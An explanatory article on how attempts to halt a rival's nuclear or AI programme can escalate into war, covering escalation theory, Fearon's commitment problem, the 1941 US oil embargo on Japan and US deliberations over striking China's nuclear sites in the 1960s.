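# How efforts to stop a rival's strategic technology programme can escalate into war

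## Why trying to stop a programme can lead to war

States that fear a rival's new weapon or technology often try to stop the rival from getting it. Since 1945 that technology has mostly been the nuclear bomb, but in the 2020s some governments have begun to treat artificial intelligence (AI) in a similar way. States use sanctions, export controls (rules that ban or require licences for the sale of listed goods, software or know-how to certain foreign buyers), sabotage, the killing of scientists, threats of force and air strikes. Sometimes the programme slows or ends and little else happens, but sometimes war follows. The United States cut off Japan's oil in 1941, in response to Japanese conquests rather than any technology, and the two countries were at war within months. A long effort to stop Iran's nuclear programme preceded the war that began in February 2026.

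Most of these measures are coercion, which means using threats, penalties or limited force to make another state stop or change what it is doing. The rival still decides whether to comply. A preventive attack is meant to take away that choice. A state launches one to stop a rival from gaining a capability in the future, when it does not believe the rival is about to attack. People often call preventive attacks "pre-emptive", but a state makes a pre-emptive attack because it believes the other side is about to attack.

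Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, treats pre-emptive and preventive war as separate problems. Pre-emption resembles a standoff between two gunslingers in a town with no sheriff. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, and each would rather live in peace than face a gunfight, but neither can trust the other to leave him alone. The danger comes from the advantage of shooting first. In a preventive war, the danger comes from one side's growing power. The side in relative decline need not expect an attack at all, but it fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival is stronger. If the rival sends its troops back to barracks, that may ease a pre-emptive fear but not a preventive one. Fearon thinks preventive motives are more common, and cites the historian A. J. P. Taylor, who held that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 started as a preventive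 war.

### How a conflict grows

*Dangerous Thresholds* (2008), a study by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, defines escalation as an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict that crosses a threshold at least one participant considers significant. Thresholds are a matter of perception, and the two sides often have different ones. During NATO's air campaign against the Bosnian Serb army in 1995, planners used cruise missiles on an air-defence target because the missiles suited the job, but Serb leaders saw their first use as a major escalation.

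Escalation is deliberate when an actor knows that others will see its action as escalation. Germany gambled in this way when it used unrestricted submarine warfare in the First World War, which brought the United States into the war much sooner than Germany had expected. Some deliberate escalation aims at a physical result, such as sinking ships. Some is meant to warn of worse to come, as was the American bombing of North Vietnam from 1965, which did not change the North Vietnamese leaders' minds. A strike on a nuclear plant can have either aim or both, and the state under attack has to guess which.

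Inadvertent escalation happens when one side acts deliberately but does not know that it is crossing a line that matters to the other. In late 1950 United Nations forces drove into North Korea, and the United States failed to see how likely China was to enter the war. China had tried to signal that it would, but the signals were too subtle, and it did not realise that the United States had missed them. Even the location of China's line was unclear. Historians long placed it at the Yalu River, on the Chinese border, but more recent research based on Chinese records places it at the 38th parallel, far to the south.

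The political scientist Barry Posen described the nuclear version of this problem in an article, *Inadvertent Nuclear War?* (1982), and at greater length in the book *Inadvertent Escalation* (1992). As the RAND analysts summarise the argument, NATO forces in a conventional war in Europe would have attacked Soviet air-defence radars and hunted Soviet missile submarines in the Arctic as part of routine military operations. Soviet leaders would have seen their early warning and their means of retaliation weaken at the same time. They might then have used nuclear weapons for fear of soon being helpless, even though nobody in NATO had meant to threaten a nuclear first strike.

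Accidental escalation comes from error, malfunction or an unauthorised act. On 24 August 1940 a small force of German bombers hit London by mistake. The Royal Air Force raided Berlin the next night, which contributed to Germany's decision to begin the Blitz.

Each kind of escalation calls for a different remedy. A government can deter a deliberate step by threatening to punish it. Threats are useless against an inadvertent step, because the other side does not realise that it is escalating. It needs to know which actions its rival would see as escalation. Preventing accidents requires training, clear orders and reliable equipment. *Dangerous Thresholds* points out that these remedies can work against each other. Forces on high alert may deter better but also have more accidents, and a government that is open about its fears may show an opponent that it is reluctant to fight.

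Writers often describe escalation as a ladder of hostile measures, ordered from mild to severe. The strategist Herman Kahn drew one with 44 rungs in 1965. The RAND analysts think this image is misleading, because nobody climbs a ladder by accident. They prefer to compare escalation to a steep mountainside, where a climber may have good reason to go down a little way and may then slide to the bottom.

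Truly inadvertent wars are rare, according to the MIT Center for International Studies' *Wars Are Not Accidents*, and few have broken out without the authority of political leaders. The Korean case is consistent with this. Mao's government deliberately sent its army across the border, although the Americans had not intended to give it a reason to do so.

### The deterrence model and the spiral model

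A state that arms to protect itself usually makes its neighbours less safe. This problem is called the security dilemma, and its best-known treatment is the political scientist Robert Jervis's *Cooperation under the Security Dilemma* (1978). A government may want a bomb only to deter invasion, but its neighbour sees a weapon that could be used against it.

In 1976 Jervis described two accounts of how conflicts escalate, which bear on how the neighbour should respond. MIT OpenCourseWare's course handout *The "Spiral Model" vs. the "Deterrence Model"* (2017) compares them.

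In the deterrence model, weakness invites attack. One state makes a concession in the hope of better behaviour, but the other concludes that its threats worked and makes more of them. When the first state finally decides to stand firm, the other no longer believes it and goes too far, setting off a war. The model therefore recommends that states stand firm from the start.

In the spiral model, one state punishes another in the hope of better behaviour, but the punishment frightens or angers the target, which then widens its aims or becomes readier to use force. The first state concludes that the punishment was too mild and increases it. A threat spiral is a sequence like this, in which each side sees the other's defensive or coercive steps as hostile and responds with stronger ones. Two states with only minor differences can end up at war this way, and in this model the remedy is conciliation.

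Suppose a rival has begun to enrich uranium, which can be used in reactor fuel or a bomb. A government following the deterrence model would impose sanctions backed by a threat of force, while one following the spiral model would offer talks and try to ease some of the rival's fears. A government cannot fully do both, and the rival's reaction may not show which was right. If the rival responds to sanctions by enriching faster, believers in deterrence will conclude that the sanctions were too weak, and believers in the spiral model will conclude that they were a mistake. Leaders also tend to misjudge their own role. They think circumstances forced them to act harshly and assume the other side knows this, so they interpret its hostility as malice or bluff.

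The handout offers some tests for choosing between the models. Firmness is safest against a state that knows it is an aggressor, because such a state takes concessions as a sign that others have not recognised its aims. Conceding is more dangerous when the rival is strong, when its claim is illegitimate, or when the concession would give it the power to take what it could not take before. A nuclear programme plainly adds to a state's power, which is a reason for firmness. But the state that most wants a bomb may be the one with the most to fear from its neighbours, which is a reason for conciliation. With some rivals either approach will work, and with others both make things worse.

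Later MIT OpenCourseWare lecture notes reserve the term "spiral model" for conflicts fed by misperception and distinguish these from tragic spirals, which stem from real competition for security. The distinction is useful because better understanding can in principle end a conflict fed by misperception, but it would not solve the problem that Fearon found in preventive war.

### The commitment problem

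Fearon asks why rational governments go to war. War destroys things of value, so there should always be some division of whatever is in dispute that both sides would prefer to fighting, yet governments sometimes fail to find it or agree on it.

One cause of war is secrecy combined with the temptation to bluff. Before Japan and Russia went to war in 1904, the Japanese army was better than most Russians believed, but Japan could not prove this without revealing how it planned to win. A state with a hidden weapons programme has a similar problem, because proving how far it has got would also show an enemy what to bomb.

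The other answer is the commitment problem. A state that is growing stronger cannot credibly promise not to use its future strength, so the two sides can fail to reach a bargain that both would prefer to war. Simple algebra shows when this happens.

Suppose two states, A and B, dispute something worth 1 in total. A is stronger for now and would win a war today with probability p. B is growing stronger, so A would win a later war with a smaller probability, q. Whoever wins, war does damage equal to a share cA of the disputed value to A and a share cB to B.

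If A fights now, it can expect p − cA.

If A waits, B will be able to fight later, which would bring it (1 − q) − cB. B will then refuse any peace that gives it less, so A can keep at most the remainder, q + cB.

A does better by attacking now if p − cA > q + cB, or, with the terms rearranged, if

**p − q > cA + cB**

The left side is the fall in A's chances. The right side is what the two states together would save by not fighting. This is a simple form of a more general condition. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) showed that bargaining breaks down when the shift in power is larger than the surplus that peace creates. The simple form assumes that both states are patient. B could give A the entire stake this year, but this year matters little compared with all the years after it, and B can only make promises about those.

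For example, if p is 0.7, q is 0.4 and each side loses 0.1 by fighting, then war now is worth 0.6 to A, while the best later peace is worth 0.5. A does better by attacking because the shift of 0.3 exceeds the combined loss of 0.2. The war is still wasteful. It leaves A with 0.6 and B with 0.2, and both would be better off if A kept 0.7 permanently and B had 0.3. B would agree to that today. But once B has grown stronger, it can expect 0.5 from a war, so it will break an agreement that gives it 0.3, and A knows this in advance. This can happen even if neither state has misread the other and B is not especially greedy.

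The formula assumes that war settles the matter for good, but a raid on laboratories or reactors may not. Suppose the attack has only a half chance of stopping the shift. A simple way to adjust for this is to count half of the benefit and all of the cost. The benefit is then 0.15 and the cost 0.2, so the attack is no longer worthwhile. Its chance of success would have to be above two in three. Among other things, this simplification leaves out the risk that a failed attack makes the rival work faster, which counts against attacking, and the chance to strike again, which counts in favour.

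The prospect of heavy retaliation might raise the cost to 0.4 for each side. The joint cost would then be 0.8, and a shift of 0.3 would not be worth a war even if the attack were certain to succeed. Only a near-total collapse in A's prospects, such as a fall from 0.95 to 0.1, would be enough. Some people expect such a collapse from superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. They fear it would give its first owner a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that one state could impose its will on all others and keep that position. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, applies Fearon's argument to this race and finds a significant risk of what it calls pre-emptive war, though in the terms used here an attack to keep a rival from getting superintelligence first would be preventive.

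The threshold depends on how one models the losses from war. In Powell's version, war destroys a fraction d of the stake, and attacking is worthwhile if (p − q)(1 − d) > d. With a shift of 0.3, that means war must destroy less than about 23 per cent of the stake. Fearon instead treats the loss as happening only once. Very patient states give a one-time loss almost no weight against an endless future, so nearly any decline is reason enough to fight, which seems too strong. In real disputes nobody knows p and q, so governments act on estimates, and an exaggerated forecast of a rival's progress can justify an attack just as well as an accurate one.

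Fearon does not claim that this logic usually causes wars by itself. Fear of Russia's growing power made German leaders more willing to take grave risks in July 1914, but they seem to have hoped at first that Russia would back down, and other causes helped bring about the war. In theory, a rising state can avoid being attacked by limiting its new strength or giving some of it away. Great powers in earlier centuries did something similar when they let their rivals take compensating territory. A cap on a nuclear programme, verified by inspectors, would serve the same purpose.

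### Why a threat needs reassurance

Giving up a programme creates a commitment problem, because the state becomes weaker and must then rely on the restraint of the government that threatened it. In 1939 Stalin wanted tiny islands from Finland to defend Leningrad. The Finns refused, largely because they believed he would use the islands to press for more, and the Winter War followed.

Coercion requires reassurance, a credible promise not to harm a state that complies or stays vulnerable. The economist Thomas Schelling pointed out in the 1960s that the threat "One more step and I shoot" stops a man only if he also believes he will not be shot once he halts. If a state expects the same punishment whether or not it complies, it would lose its programme by complying and gain nothing in return.

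Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro argue in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* (2021) that the power that makes a strong state's threats believable also makes its promises hard to believe. After winning one concession, it can easily demand another. More power may therefore make coercion either more or less likely to succeed. They argue that a strong state should benefit from a reputation for restraint, earned by leaving alone those who complied in the past.

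They tested this in March 2018 on 1,028 Americans, who read about an imaginary crisis in 2025 in which China demanded that the United States recognise Chinese sovereignty over islands that Japan administers. The researchers varied which country had military superiority in the region, and whether China had kept an earlier bargain with Vietnam or had later demanded more. Greater Chinese power made the threats more credible and the assurances less credible. A record of restraint made the assurances more credible, and respondents were more willing to accept the demand when they believed both the threats and the assurances. The respondents were members of the public reading a story, with nothing at stake. The researchers reply that ordinary people probably attend more to the immediate threat than leaders do, which would make any effect of assurances harder to detect.

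*The Art of Coercion* (Pauly, 2025) finds that strong states prevail in only about a third of their attempts at coercion, and attributes much of the failure to targets' fear of being punished even if they comply. Historical cases fit this explanation, though they are weaker evidence than an experiment would be. In 2002 and 2003 the American government would not promise that Saddam Hussein could stay in power if he gave up forbidden weapons, so he had little reason to cooperate. Libya's Muammar al-Gadhafi did get assurances before he dismantled his nuclear programme after 2003, but the United States intervened militarily against his regime in 2011, which gives other governments reason to doubt such promises.

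### Four routes to war

Pressure on a programme can lead to war if the target retaliates, speeds up or hides the programme, or strikes first because it expects to lose the chance later. It can also lead to war by drawing in other states.

Retaliation is the most obvious way that trying to stop a programme can lead to war. A government that plans a strike may count on escalation dominance, the ability to raise the stakes in ways the other side cannot match. RAND analysts found that even a much stronger state has difficulty achieving this against a committed opponent. Weaker opponents more often escalated in turn, and looked for a form of attack to which the stronger side was vulnerable.

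A target may also respond to an attack by speeding up its programme or hiding it. The attack gives the target's leaders a reason to think they need the weapon, and hiding the programme makes it harder for the attacker to judge how soon the weapon will be ready. The attacker may then strike again on worse information.

For the target, the commitment problem takes the form of a closing window. An embargo that drains its fuel, or a campaign that wears down its defences, lowers its chance of winning a later war. If the expected fall outweighs what both sides together would lose by fighting, the target has reason to fight at once. The coercing state has then created the shift in power that makes war attractive. It can reverse that shift by lifting an embargo, whereas it could not undo a rival's economic growth. But this possibility reduces the target's reason to fight only if the target believes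 the coercing state will act on it. Jervis describes the last stage, in which leaders come to see war as inevitable and a first strike as the only way to limit the destruction. New nuclear powers are under particular pressure to strike first because they may lose their few weapons if they do not use them.

Other states can enter the war because of treaties, geography or the target's own choice. In 1914 Germany tried hard through diplomacy to keep Britain out of the war, but the German army's mobilisation plan sent troops into Belgium, which Britain had a treaty commitment to defend. The chancellor does not seem to have understood what the plan required. In 1991, when Iraq could not stop the American-led air attacks, it deliberately widened the war by firing ballistic missiles at Israel, though Israel did not join the fighting.

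## The oil embargo on Japan, 1940–1941

The United States cut its exports to Japan step by step in 1940 and 1941, and Japan attacked it in December 1941. This is the best-known case of economic pressure leading to war. The American government wanted to slow Japan's expansion in Asia and weaken its capacity to make war, not to stop a single technology.

Japan had annexed Korea in 1910, seized Manchuria in 1931 and invaded China in 1937. By the start of 1941 it held much of northern and central China and all the major ports, but it could not finish the war. The fighting used up oil, which made Japan more dependent on American supplies. In 1936 the government had also adopted a programme that called for expansion into South-East Asia, where the British, Dutch and French colonies had oil, rubber and tin.

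### From licences to a freeze

American sanctions began mildly. In late 1939 President Franklin Roosevelt imposed a "moral embargo" on aircraft sales, but according to CIMSEC, a maritime-security website, his administration thought restricting oil sales was too dangerous. Joseph Grew, the ambassador in Tokyo, had warned that if Japan lost its oil supplies, it would probably send its fleet to take the Dutch East Indies.

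*Japan's Decision for War in 1941*, a study for the US Army by Record (2009), traces the steps that followed. The United States ended its commercial treaty with Japan in January 1940. In July a new law let the president ban or license exports of goods vital to national defence, and Roosevelt stopped sales to Japan of high-octane aviation fuel, some lubricants and certain grades of steel and scrap iron. The bans were extended to all scrap iron in September, iron ore and steel in December, and copper in January 1941. American rearmament needed most of these materials, which gave the bans a respectable justification. The bans forced Japanese steel mills to draw down their stocks and run well below capacity.

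Japan did not change course. In September 1940 it signed the Tripartite Pact with Germany and Italy, hoping to deter the United States. In June 1941 its oil talks with the Dutch East Indies collapsed. On 2 July an Imperial Conference, a meeting of ministers and commanders before the emperor, approved a move into southern French Indochina and accepted the risk of war with Britain and the United States. Troops went in later that month, which brought Malaya, Singapore and the Dutch oilfields within reach.

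On 26 July Roosevelt froze Japanese assets in the United States, against the advice of the head of the navy, Admiral Harold Stark. Britain and the Netherlands took similar measures. *Shift of Emphasis in National Policy from Political to Military Strategy*, a post-war monograph on Japanese planning, reports that the embargo completely surprised Japan's government and high command. Japan had moved into Indochina partly to frighten the Dutch into selling it oil.

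### How the freeze became an embargo

The freeze order still allowed oil sales, but a Japanese buyer needed both an export licence from the State Department and a Treasury permit to release the dollars to pay. Roosevelt told a cabinet colleague that he would put a noose around Japan's neck and "give it a jerk now and then". He expected some oil to keep flowing. He had said in October 1940 that a complete cut-off would force Japan to attack the Dutch East Indies, and repeated this two days after ordering the freeze.

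Dean Acheson at the State Department and Henry Morgenthau at the Treasury had wanted harsher sanctions for years, and their departments refused every Japanese request. Acheson believed that any rational Japanese leader would expect an attack on the United States to end in disaster. When Roosevelt returned in August from meeting Winston Churchill, he discovered that all oil exports to Japan had stopped and did not resume them.

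Historians disagree about whether Roosevelt had wanted the embargo all along. Miller, in *Bankrupting the Enemy* (2007), blames the officials. He argues that Roosevelt used a forgotten clause of a 1917 law as a temporary gambit to bring Japan to its senses, and that Acheson quietly made it much more severe. Japan could not easily pay another way, because the order also stopped it from selling gold to the US Treasury, the only open gold market left. Lehmann (2009) argues instead that the embargo was deliberate and part of a long-standing policy. The United States had ended loans to Japan in 1932 and had managed its trade with Japan from 1933. Record also mentions some evidence that, after Germany invaded the Soviet Union in June 1941, Roosevelt hardened his line to turn Japan's attention south, away from Siberia.

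Roosevelt's own remarks favour Miller's account of July. They support it much less for the period after August, because by then he knew what his officials had done and could have reversed it. Record can only guess why he did not. Roosevelt may have thought that a reversal would look like a retreat, or that war was now certain. He also needed the anti-Japanese members of his cabinet to support his policy in Europe. If Miller is right, the embargo began as a nearly accidental escalation, because officials went further than the president had authorised, and became deliberate policy a few weeks later.

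### How the oil figures became a deadline

Japan imported about 90 per cent of its oil, and 75 to 80 per cent of those imports came from the United States. The Dutch East Indies was the only other convenient source that could meet Japan's needs.

No Japanese leader disputed that each month of waiting used up oil the country could not replace, but they gave different estimates of how long stocks would last. Admiral Osami Nagano, the navy's chief of staff, told the emperor that the fleet had enough oil for a year and a half of war. Teiichi Suzuki, head of the board that planned the war economy, said in September that liquid fuel would run out by the following June or July, even with strict limits on civilian use. In November Hideki Tojo, by then prime minister, said the armed forces' oil would last two years.

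On 30 October Suzuki presented projections for a war that would begin in early December, with Japan capturing the southern oilfields within four or five months. Japan would start the war with 8.4 million tons of oil in storage.

| Year of war | Expected production (tons) | Stock at year's end (tons) |
|---|---|---|
| First | 850,000 | 2,550,000 |
| Second | 2,600,000 | 150,000 |
| Third | 5,300,000 | 700,000 |

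The second row implies that Japan would use about 5 million tons that year (2.55 million plus 2.6 million, less 0.15 million). At that rate, the original 8.4 million tons would have lasted about 20 months without new supplies. Even if the plan went well, Japan would have less than a fortnight's oil left after two years of war. Suzuki calculated that if the war started in March instead, demand would exceed supply by the middle of the second year.

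Japan's leaders had begun to set firm dates well before this. At the conference of 6 September, they decided to finish preparing for war by the end of October, and to go to war if the United States had not met Japan's demands by early October, according to *The 6th Imperial Conference*, a commentary from JACAR, Japan's online archive of historical records. On 24 September the army and navy chiefs demanded a final decision by 15 October. They wanted to complete most of the southern campaign by mid-March in case the Soviet Union attacked, so it had to start by mid-November.

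The prime minister, Fumimaro Konoe, tried to extend the talks. Tojo, then war minister, refused because an agreement would have required concessions in China. Konoe resigned and Tojo replaced him on 18 October. The emperor instructed Tojo to reconsider the question without regard to the September decision, but after a week of meetings the new government reached nearly the same conclusion. The conference of 5 November set the war for early December unless diplomacy succeeded by midnight on 30 November. The carriers sailed for Hawaii on 26 November, the final conference approved the war on 1 December, and Japan attacked Pearl Harbor on 7 December.

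As its oil ran down, Japan also expected its navy to weaken relative to the US Navy. In late 1941 it had about 70 per cent of the US Navy's tonnage. Japanese planners projected 65 per cent for 1942, 50 per cent for 1943 and 30 per cent for 1944, because Congress had approved an enormous building programme in July 1940. If Acheson had ended the embargo by granting every permit, Japan would have regained its oil but still faced this naval decline, which was an ordinary commitment problem.

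Few Japanese leaders expected to win a long war. This is a problem for the theory of preventive war, because a state with poor chances cannot lose much by waiting. If Japan's chance of winning in 1941 was 0.2, it could fall by 0.2 at most, so war made sense only if the two sides' combined losses would be less than a fifth of the value of what they were fighting over. Japan's leaders assumed something like this. They planned to seize South-East Asia, fortify the islands around it and inflict such heavy losses that the Americans would settle. They also valued the empire very highly, which made any given loss look smaller by comparison. Their position was getting worse, as they believed, but they badly underestimated the losses the war would bring.

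The embargo gave Japan a reason to move south, but it also does not fully explain why Japan attacked the United States, since the oil was in Dutch territory. In *Japan's Decision for War*, the US Army historian Morton suggests that attacking the United States was perhaps Japan's greatest mistake. In a Gallup poll of February 1941, only 39 per cent of Americans supported risking war to keep Japan out of the Dutch East Indies and Singapore. But the Japanese navy insisted that Britain and the United States were strategically inseparable, and the American-held Philippines lay beside the sea route to the oil. Japan attacked Hawaii because it believed that the Americans would fight anyway.

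### What would have ended the embargo

The secretary of state, Cordell Hull, set out the last American terms in a note on 26 November. The note required Japan to withdraw its forces from China and Indochina and support no Chinese government except Chiang Kai-shek's. Tojo told the final conference that the Americans also wanted Japan to nullify the Tripartite Pact.

Japan had made two offers. Under Plan A, most of its troops would leave China within two years of a peace settlement, but some would stay in the north and on the island of Hainan for what officials informally put at about 25 years. Plan B set most of the China question aside. Japan would advance no further than Indochina and pull back to its northern part. In return, the United States would restore trade, supply oil and stop hindering Japan's efforts to make peace with China, which in practice meant ending American help to Chiang.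 Hull considered accepting these terms "virtually a surrender".

American officials also drafted a temporary truce. Stark and the army's chief war planner, Leonard Gerow, supported it because it would give them time to finish the defences of the Philippines. Chiang protested sharply and Churchill backed him. Hull thought Japan was unlikely to accept, and Roosevelt dropped the plan. The Japanese government never received the proposal, so nobody knows how it would have responded. A delay of a few months might have mattered a great deal, since Japanese planners believed that by March 1942 American reinforcements would make their attack extremely hazardous. For the same reason, they had little cause to want a truce unless it came with enough oil to make up for the lost time.

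Japan's leaders were divided over whether to accept the permanent terms. Some wanted a settlement. Nagano advised the emperor in the summer to drop the Tripartite Pact and reach an agreement, and Konoe pleaded with Tojo in October to give in for a time. But the army had 180,000 dead in China and would not leave, and the navy's leaders would not say outright that the war was unwinnable. Konoe's government, which might have compromised, fell over the issue.

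Tokyo also doubted that compliance would end the pressure. A paper prepared for the September conference predicted that if Japan gave way, the United States would demand "more and more concessions" as its military position grew stronger. Japan's leaders were not even sure what the United States was already demanding. On 1 December the president of the Privy Council asked whether "China" in the American note included Manchuria, and the foreign minister replied that he was not sure, but believed it did. A clear answer from Washington could have made the terms less frightening, but it would probably not have been enough, because the army also insisted on keeping troops in northern China.

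The embargo remained reversible to the end. On 2 December the Japanese navy told its forces they would turn back if the two governments reached a settlement.

### Why the pressure failed

The political scientist Scott Sagan, whose 1988 account Record quotes, rejects the idea that Japan's decision was irrational and finds "a prolonged, agonizing debate between two repugnant alternatives". The prospect of defeat deters a government only if it can accept the consequences of not fighting. By the autumn of 1941 Japanese leaders thought that peace meant economic ruin or the loss of their empire, so the prospect of a war they would probably lose did little to deter them. Grew warned Washington in early November that Japan might risk "national hara kiri" rather than yield.

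American military threats did not deter Japan. Roosevelt never told Tokyo plainly that he would fight for South-East Asia, and he could not be sure Congress would let him. He kept the fleet at Pearl Harbor as a deterrent, which put it within reach of Japanese carriers. The bombers he sent to the Philippines gave Japan another reason to strike before more arrived.

Dale Copeland, another political scientist, puts the cause earlier. In *Economic Interdependence and War* he argues, as Fordham (2016) summarises it, that leaders worry about their future access to vital markets. Dependence on a trading partner should then favour peace while a government expects trade to continue, and war once it expects to lose that trade. His *A Tragic Choice* (2011) applies the idea of preventive motives to Japan. On this logic the bans of 1940 were dangerous even though they spared most oil, because they gave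 Japanese leaders reason to expect further cuts. When those leaders approved the move into Indochina on 2 July 1941, they already feared an oil embargo. Roosevelt's original plan to keep Japan in constant doubt about its next shipment looks risky too. Even if Acheson had followed it, Japan would have had a strong reason to look for oil elsewhere.

Others think Japan's aims made war likely whatever Washington did about oil. The National Interest's *How Imperial Japan's War on China Led to War with America* accepts that a compromise could have prevented the Pacific War, but only by enabling Japan's brutal occupation of China. Washington also had its own reason to resist a Japanese advance, because the United States needed raw materials from South-East Asia, as Marshall (1995) stresses in *To Have and Have Not*.

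Japan's decision to move south came before the freeze, which gives this view some support. But on 2 July Japan's leaders accepted a risk of war without choosing war. In the first half of 1941 Japan had no plan for fighting the United States, Britain, the Netherlands and China together, and it drew one up only in the weeks after the embargo. Japan's ambitions made an eventual clash with the Western powers likely, but the embargo explains much better why war came in December 1941.

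The historian Nicholas Mulder argues more broadly in *The Economic Weapon* (2022) that the fear of sanctions in this period encouraged expansion as well as restraining it. The League of Nations, the international organisation founded after the First World War, hoped that the threat of a blockade would prevent aggression, and in 1925 such pressure helped stop a war between Greece and Bulgaria. Germany, Italy and Japan also feared sanctions, but they had the means to seize land and raw materials. They tried to make themselves safe from a blockade by doing so, which brought on more sanctions. *How the Drive for Autarchy Caused WWII*, a ChinaTalk interview with Mulder, uses the phrase "temporal claustrophobia" for the feeling that time is running out, which can push a state into war.

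The records of the 1941 conferences show this feeling clearly, and show sanctions leading directly to a plan to seize oilfields. The earlier part of the cycle is harder to establish. Japan had suffered no comparable embargo when it took Manchuria in 1931, so the argument there depends on its fear of future sanctions. The Japanese army had other reasons for wanting an empire on the mainland, and how much that fear added to them is hard to determine.

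## Strikes considered and not carried out: China in the 1960s and North Korea in 1994

Japan attacked in 1941 partly because it thought time was running out. American leaders had a similar worry about China in the early 1960s and North Korea in 1994. Each country was moving towards a nuclear bomb, and an attack would become harder the longer the United States waited. In both cases the United States considered air strikes but did not carry them out. China tested its first bomb in October 1964 and North Korea in October 2006. The Soviet Union also held back from attacking China's nuclear sites in 1969, but its threats frightened Chinese leaders into putting nuclear missiles on alert.

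### American plans against China, 1961–1964

American pressure had helped start the Chinese programme, as Burr and Richelson (2000) recount in *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"*. Mao Zedong ordered a full-scale effort to build a bomb in January 1955, during a confrontation with the United States over islands in the Taiwan Strait. A second crisis there in 1958, and the presence of American nuclear weapons on Taiwan, made him more certain of this decision. The Soviet Union gave help at first but began to withdraw it in 1959.

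President John F. Kennedy expected China to be one of America's main antagonists by the late 1960s. In January 1963 his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, told the director of the CIA that Kennedy considered a nuclear China intolerable and wanted to be ready to act unless China agreed to stop its nuclear programme. William Foster, the head of the arms control agency, later remembered Kennedy thinking aloud about an "anonymous airplane" that could destroy China's nuclear plants.

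The Pentagon asked the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, what might induce China to sign a treaty banning nuclear tests. Their answer, in April 1963, covered propaganda, blockade, sabotage, air attack, a South Korean invasion of North Korea and the use of a tactical nuclear weapon on a Chinese target. But General Curtis LeMay, who signed the covering memo, called overt force unrealistic. He warned that China might sign under duress and then break the treaty, and that the United States would run a serious risk of retaliation and escalation if it acted alone. The chiefs thought Soviet cooperation might make the difference between escalation and a quick Chinese surrender.

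Kennedy had already raised the subject with the Soviet premier, Nikita Khrushchev, in 1961, without success. Bundy tried the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, in May 1963, but Dobrynin instead complained about an American plan for a NATO missile force that would give West Germany a say over nuclear weapons. Kennedy was willing to consider giving up that force in a deal, but his secretary of state, Dean Rusk, objected. Glenn Seaborg, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, mentioned the possibility of an "accidental drop" on Chinese nuclear facilities in his diary entry about a White House meeting on 21 June. According to Unredacted's *The Possibility of an Accidental Drop on Chinese Nuclear Facilities* (2014), this passage is missing from the State Department's official published record.

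In July Kennedy sent Averell Harriman to Moscow to negotiate the test ban and to find out whether Khrushchev would act against the Chinese programme or accept American action against it. Khrushchev showed no interest. He said that a China with the bomb would become "more restrained", since those who lacked nuclear weapons shouted the loudest. He also had political reasons to refuse, because China was still a fellow communist state and news that he had plotted against it with the Americans would have badly damaged his standing with communist parties abroad.

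The United States continued to consider what it could do about China's nuclear programme without Khrushchev. The Nationalist government on Taiwan suggested a commando raid. Kennedy asked its envoy, Chiang Ching-kuo, whether 300 to 500 men could fly as far as Baotou, in northern China, without being shot down. He did not want another operation like the Bay of Pigs, the failed invasion of Cuba in 1961. In December 1963 the Joint Chiefs completed a plan for a conventional air attack on China's nuclear plants, but it needed so many sorties that they proposed studying a nuclear attack instead.

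### The case against attacking China

Until late 1963 no civilian official had analysed a strike in detail. Robert Johnson, an East Asia specialist at the State Department, had first examined how much harm a Chinese bomb would do, and concluded that it would not change the balance of military power in Asia. The United States could hit China with nuclear weapons and China could not hit back at American territory, so China was very unlikely to use the bomb first unless the mainland came under serious attack. He expected China to use its new status to put political pressure on its neighbours, which Washington could counter by reassuring them.

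In his April 1964 study of a possible attack, he concluded that an American air attack would take too many sorties to destroy the targets completely. Taiwan's air force could not destroy them, and neither could any agents in China. A team of 100 saboteurs dropped from the air might badly damage one plant but would probably not destroy it, and attacking several plants at nearly the same time would be harder still.

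Robert Johnson accepted that preventing a Chinese bomb would have benefits, since India would lose its immediate reason to build one and Japan might too. But he estimated that an attack would gain only four or five years. China would probably rebuild underground, with better air defences. The Americans might also miss some of the sites, and China might retaliate against Taiwan or American bases in East Asia. Even if the two countries were already fighting in Laos or Vietnam, he warned, Beijing or Moscow could mistake bombers flying deep into China for the start of an attack on the whole mainland, which would have been a case of inadvertent escalation.

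In the bargaining model's terms, he was arguing that the coming shift in power was small, that an attack would only delay it and that the costs could be large. Bundy and a colleague disliked a summary of the first study because they thought it underestimated the political consequences of a Chinese bomb. They could agree with him about the military risks of a strike and still disagree about whether it was worthwhile.

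American intelligence was even worse than Robert Johnson feared. Analysts assumed that China's first bomb would use plutonium, and they mistook a plant at Baotou that made a uranium compound for the reactor that would produce the plutonium. China was producing highly enriched uranium at Lanzhou, where the plant had its first satisfactory output in January 1964, while Robert Johnson still thought it was incomplete. A successful raid on Baotou alone would have left the Lanzhou plant standing. As late as 26 August 1964, the CIA's analysts expected no test until the next year, although satellite photographs showed a test tower at Lop Nur in western China.

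On 15 September President Lyndon Johnson's senior advisers decided that letting China test was better than taking "unprovoked unilateral" military action. They kept open the option of striking the plants if war broke out for another reason, and proposed one more approach to Moscow. Johnson agreed the same day. On 25 September Dobrynin told Bundy that Chinese nuclear weapons had no importance against the Soviet Union or the United States. China exploded its bomb on 16 October.

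It is not clear which argument influenced the president most. He had received a short summary of Robert Johnson's conclusions in the spring, but there is no evidence that he saw the full study of an attack. He was campaigning for election as the candidate of peace, and he wanted to avoid war with China over Vietnam. The Soviet Union was not offering the cooperation that the Joint Chiefs had considered so important.

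China promised never to use nuclear weapons first and remained cautious, much as the State Department had predicted. Burr and Richelson think an attack would have done far more harm than good. The decision not to attack also had drawbacks, since India tested a nuclear device in 1974 and Pakistan later built its own bomb. But a raid that set China's programme back only four or five years might well have delayed these developments without preventing them, and would have given China a stronger reason to want a large arsenal.

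### The Soviet threat of 1969

By 1969 China and the Soviet Union had become enemies. On 2 March Chinese troops ambushed Soviet border guards on Zhenbao, an uninhabited island in the Ussuri River. Gerson argues in *The Sino-Soviet Border Conflict* (2010) that Mao intended a single, limited blow to deter Soviet aggression. Soviet leaders saw it as aggression by an increasingly hostile neighbour, and fought back on the island on 15 March. Over the following months they offered border talks and made nuclear threats in newspapers and broadcasts. The Chinese premier, Zhou Enlai, thought this was "an empty show of strength".

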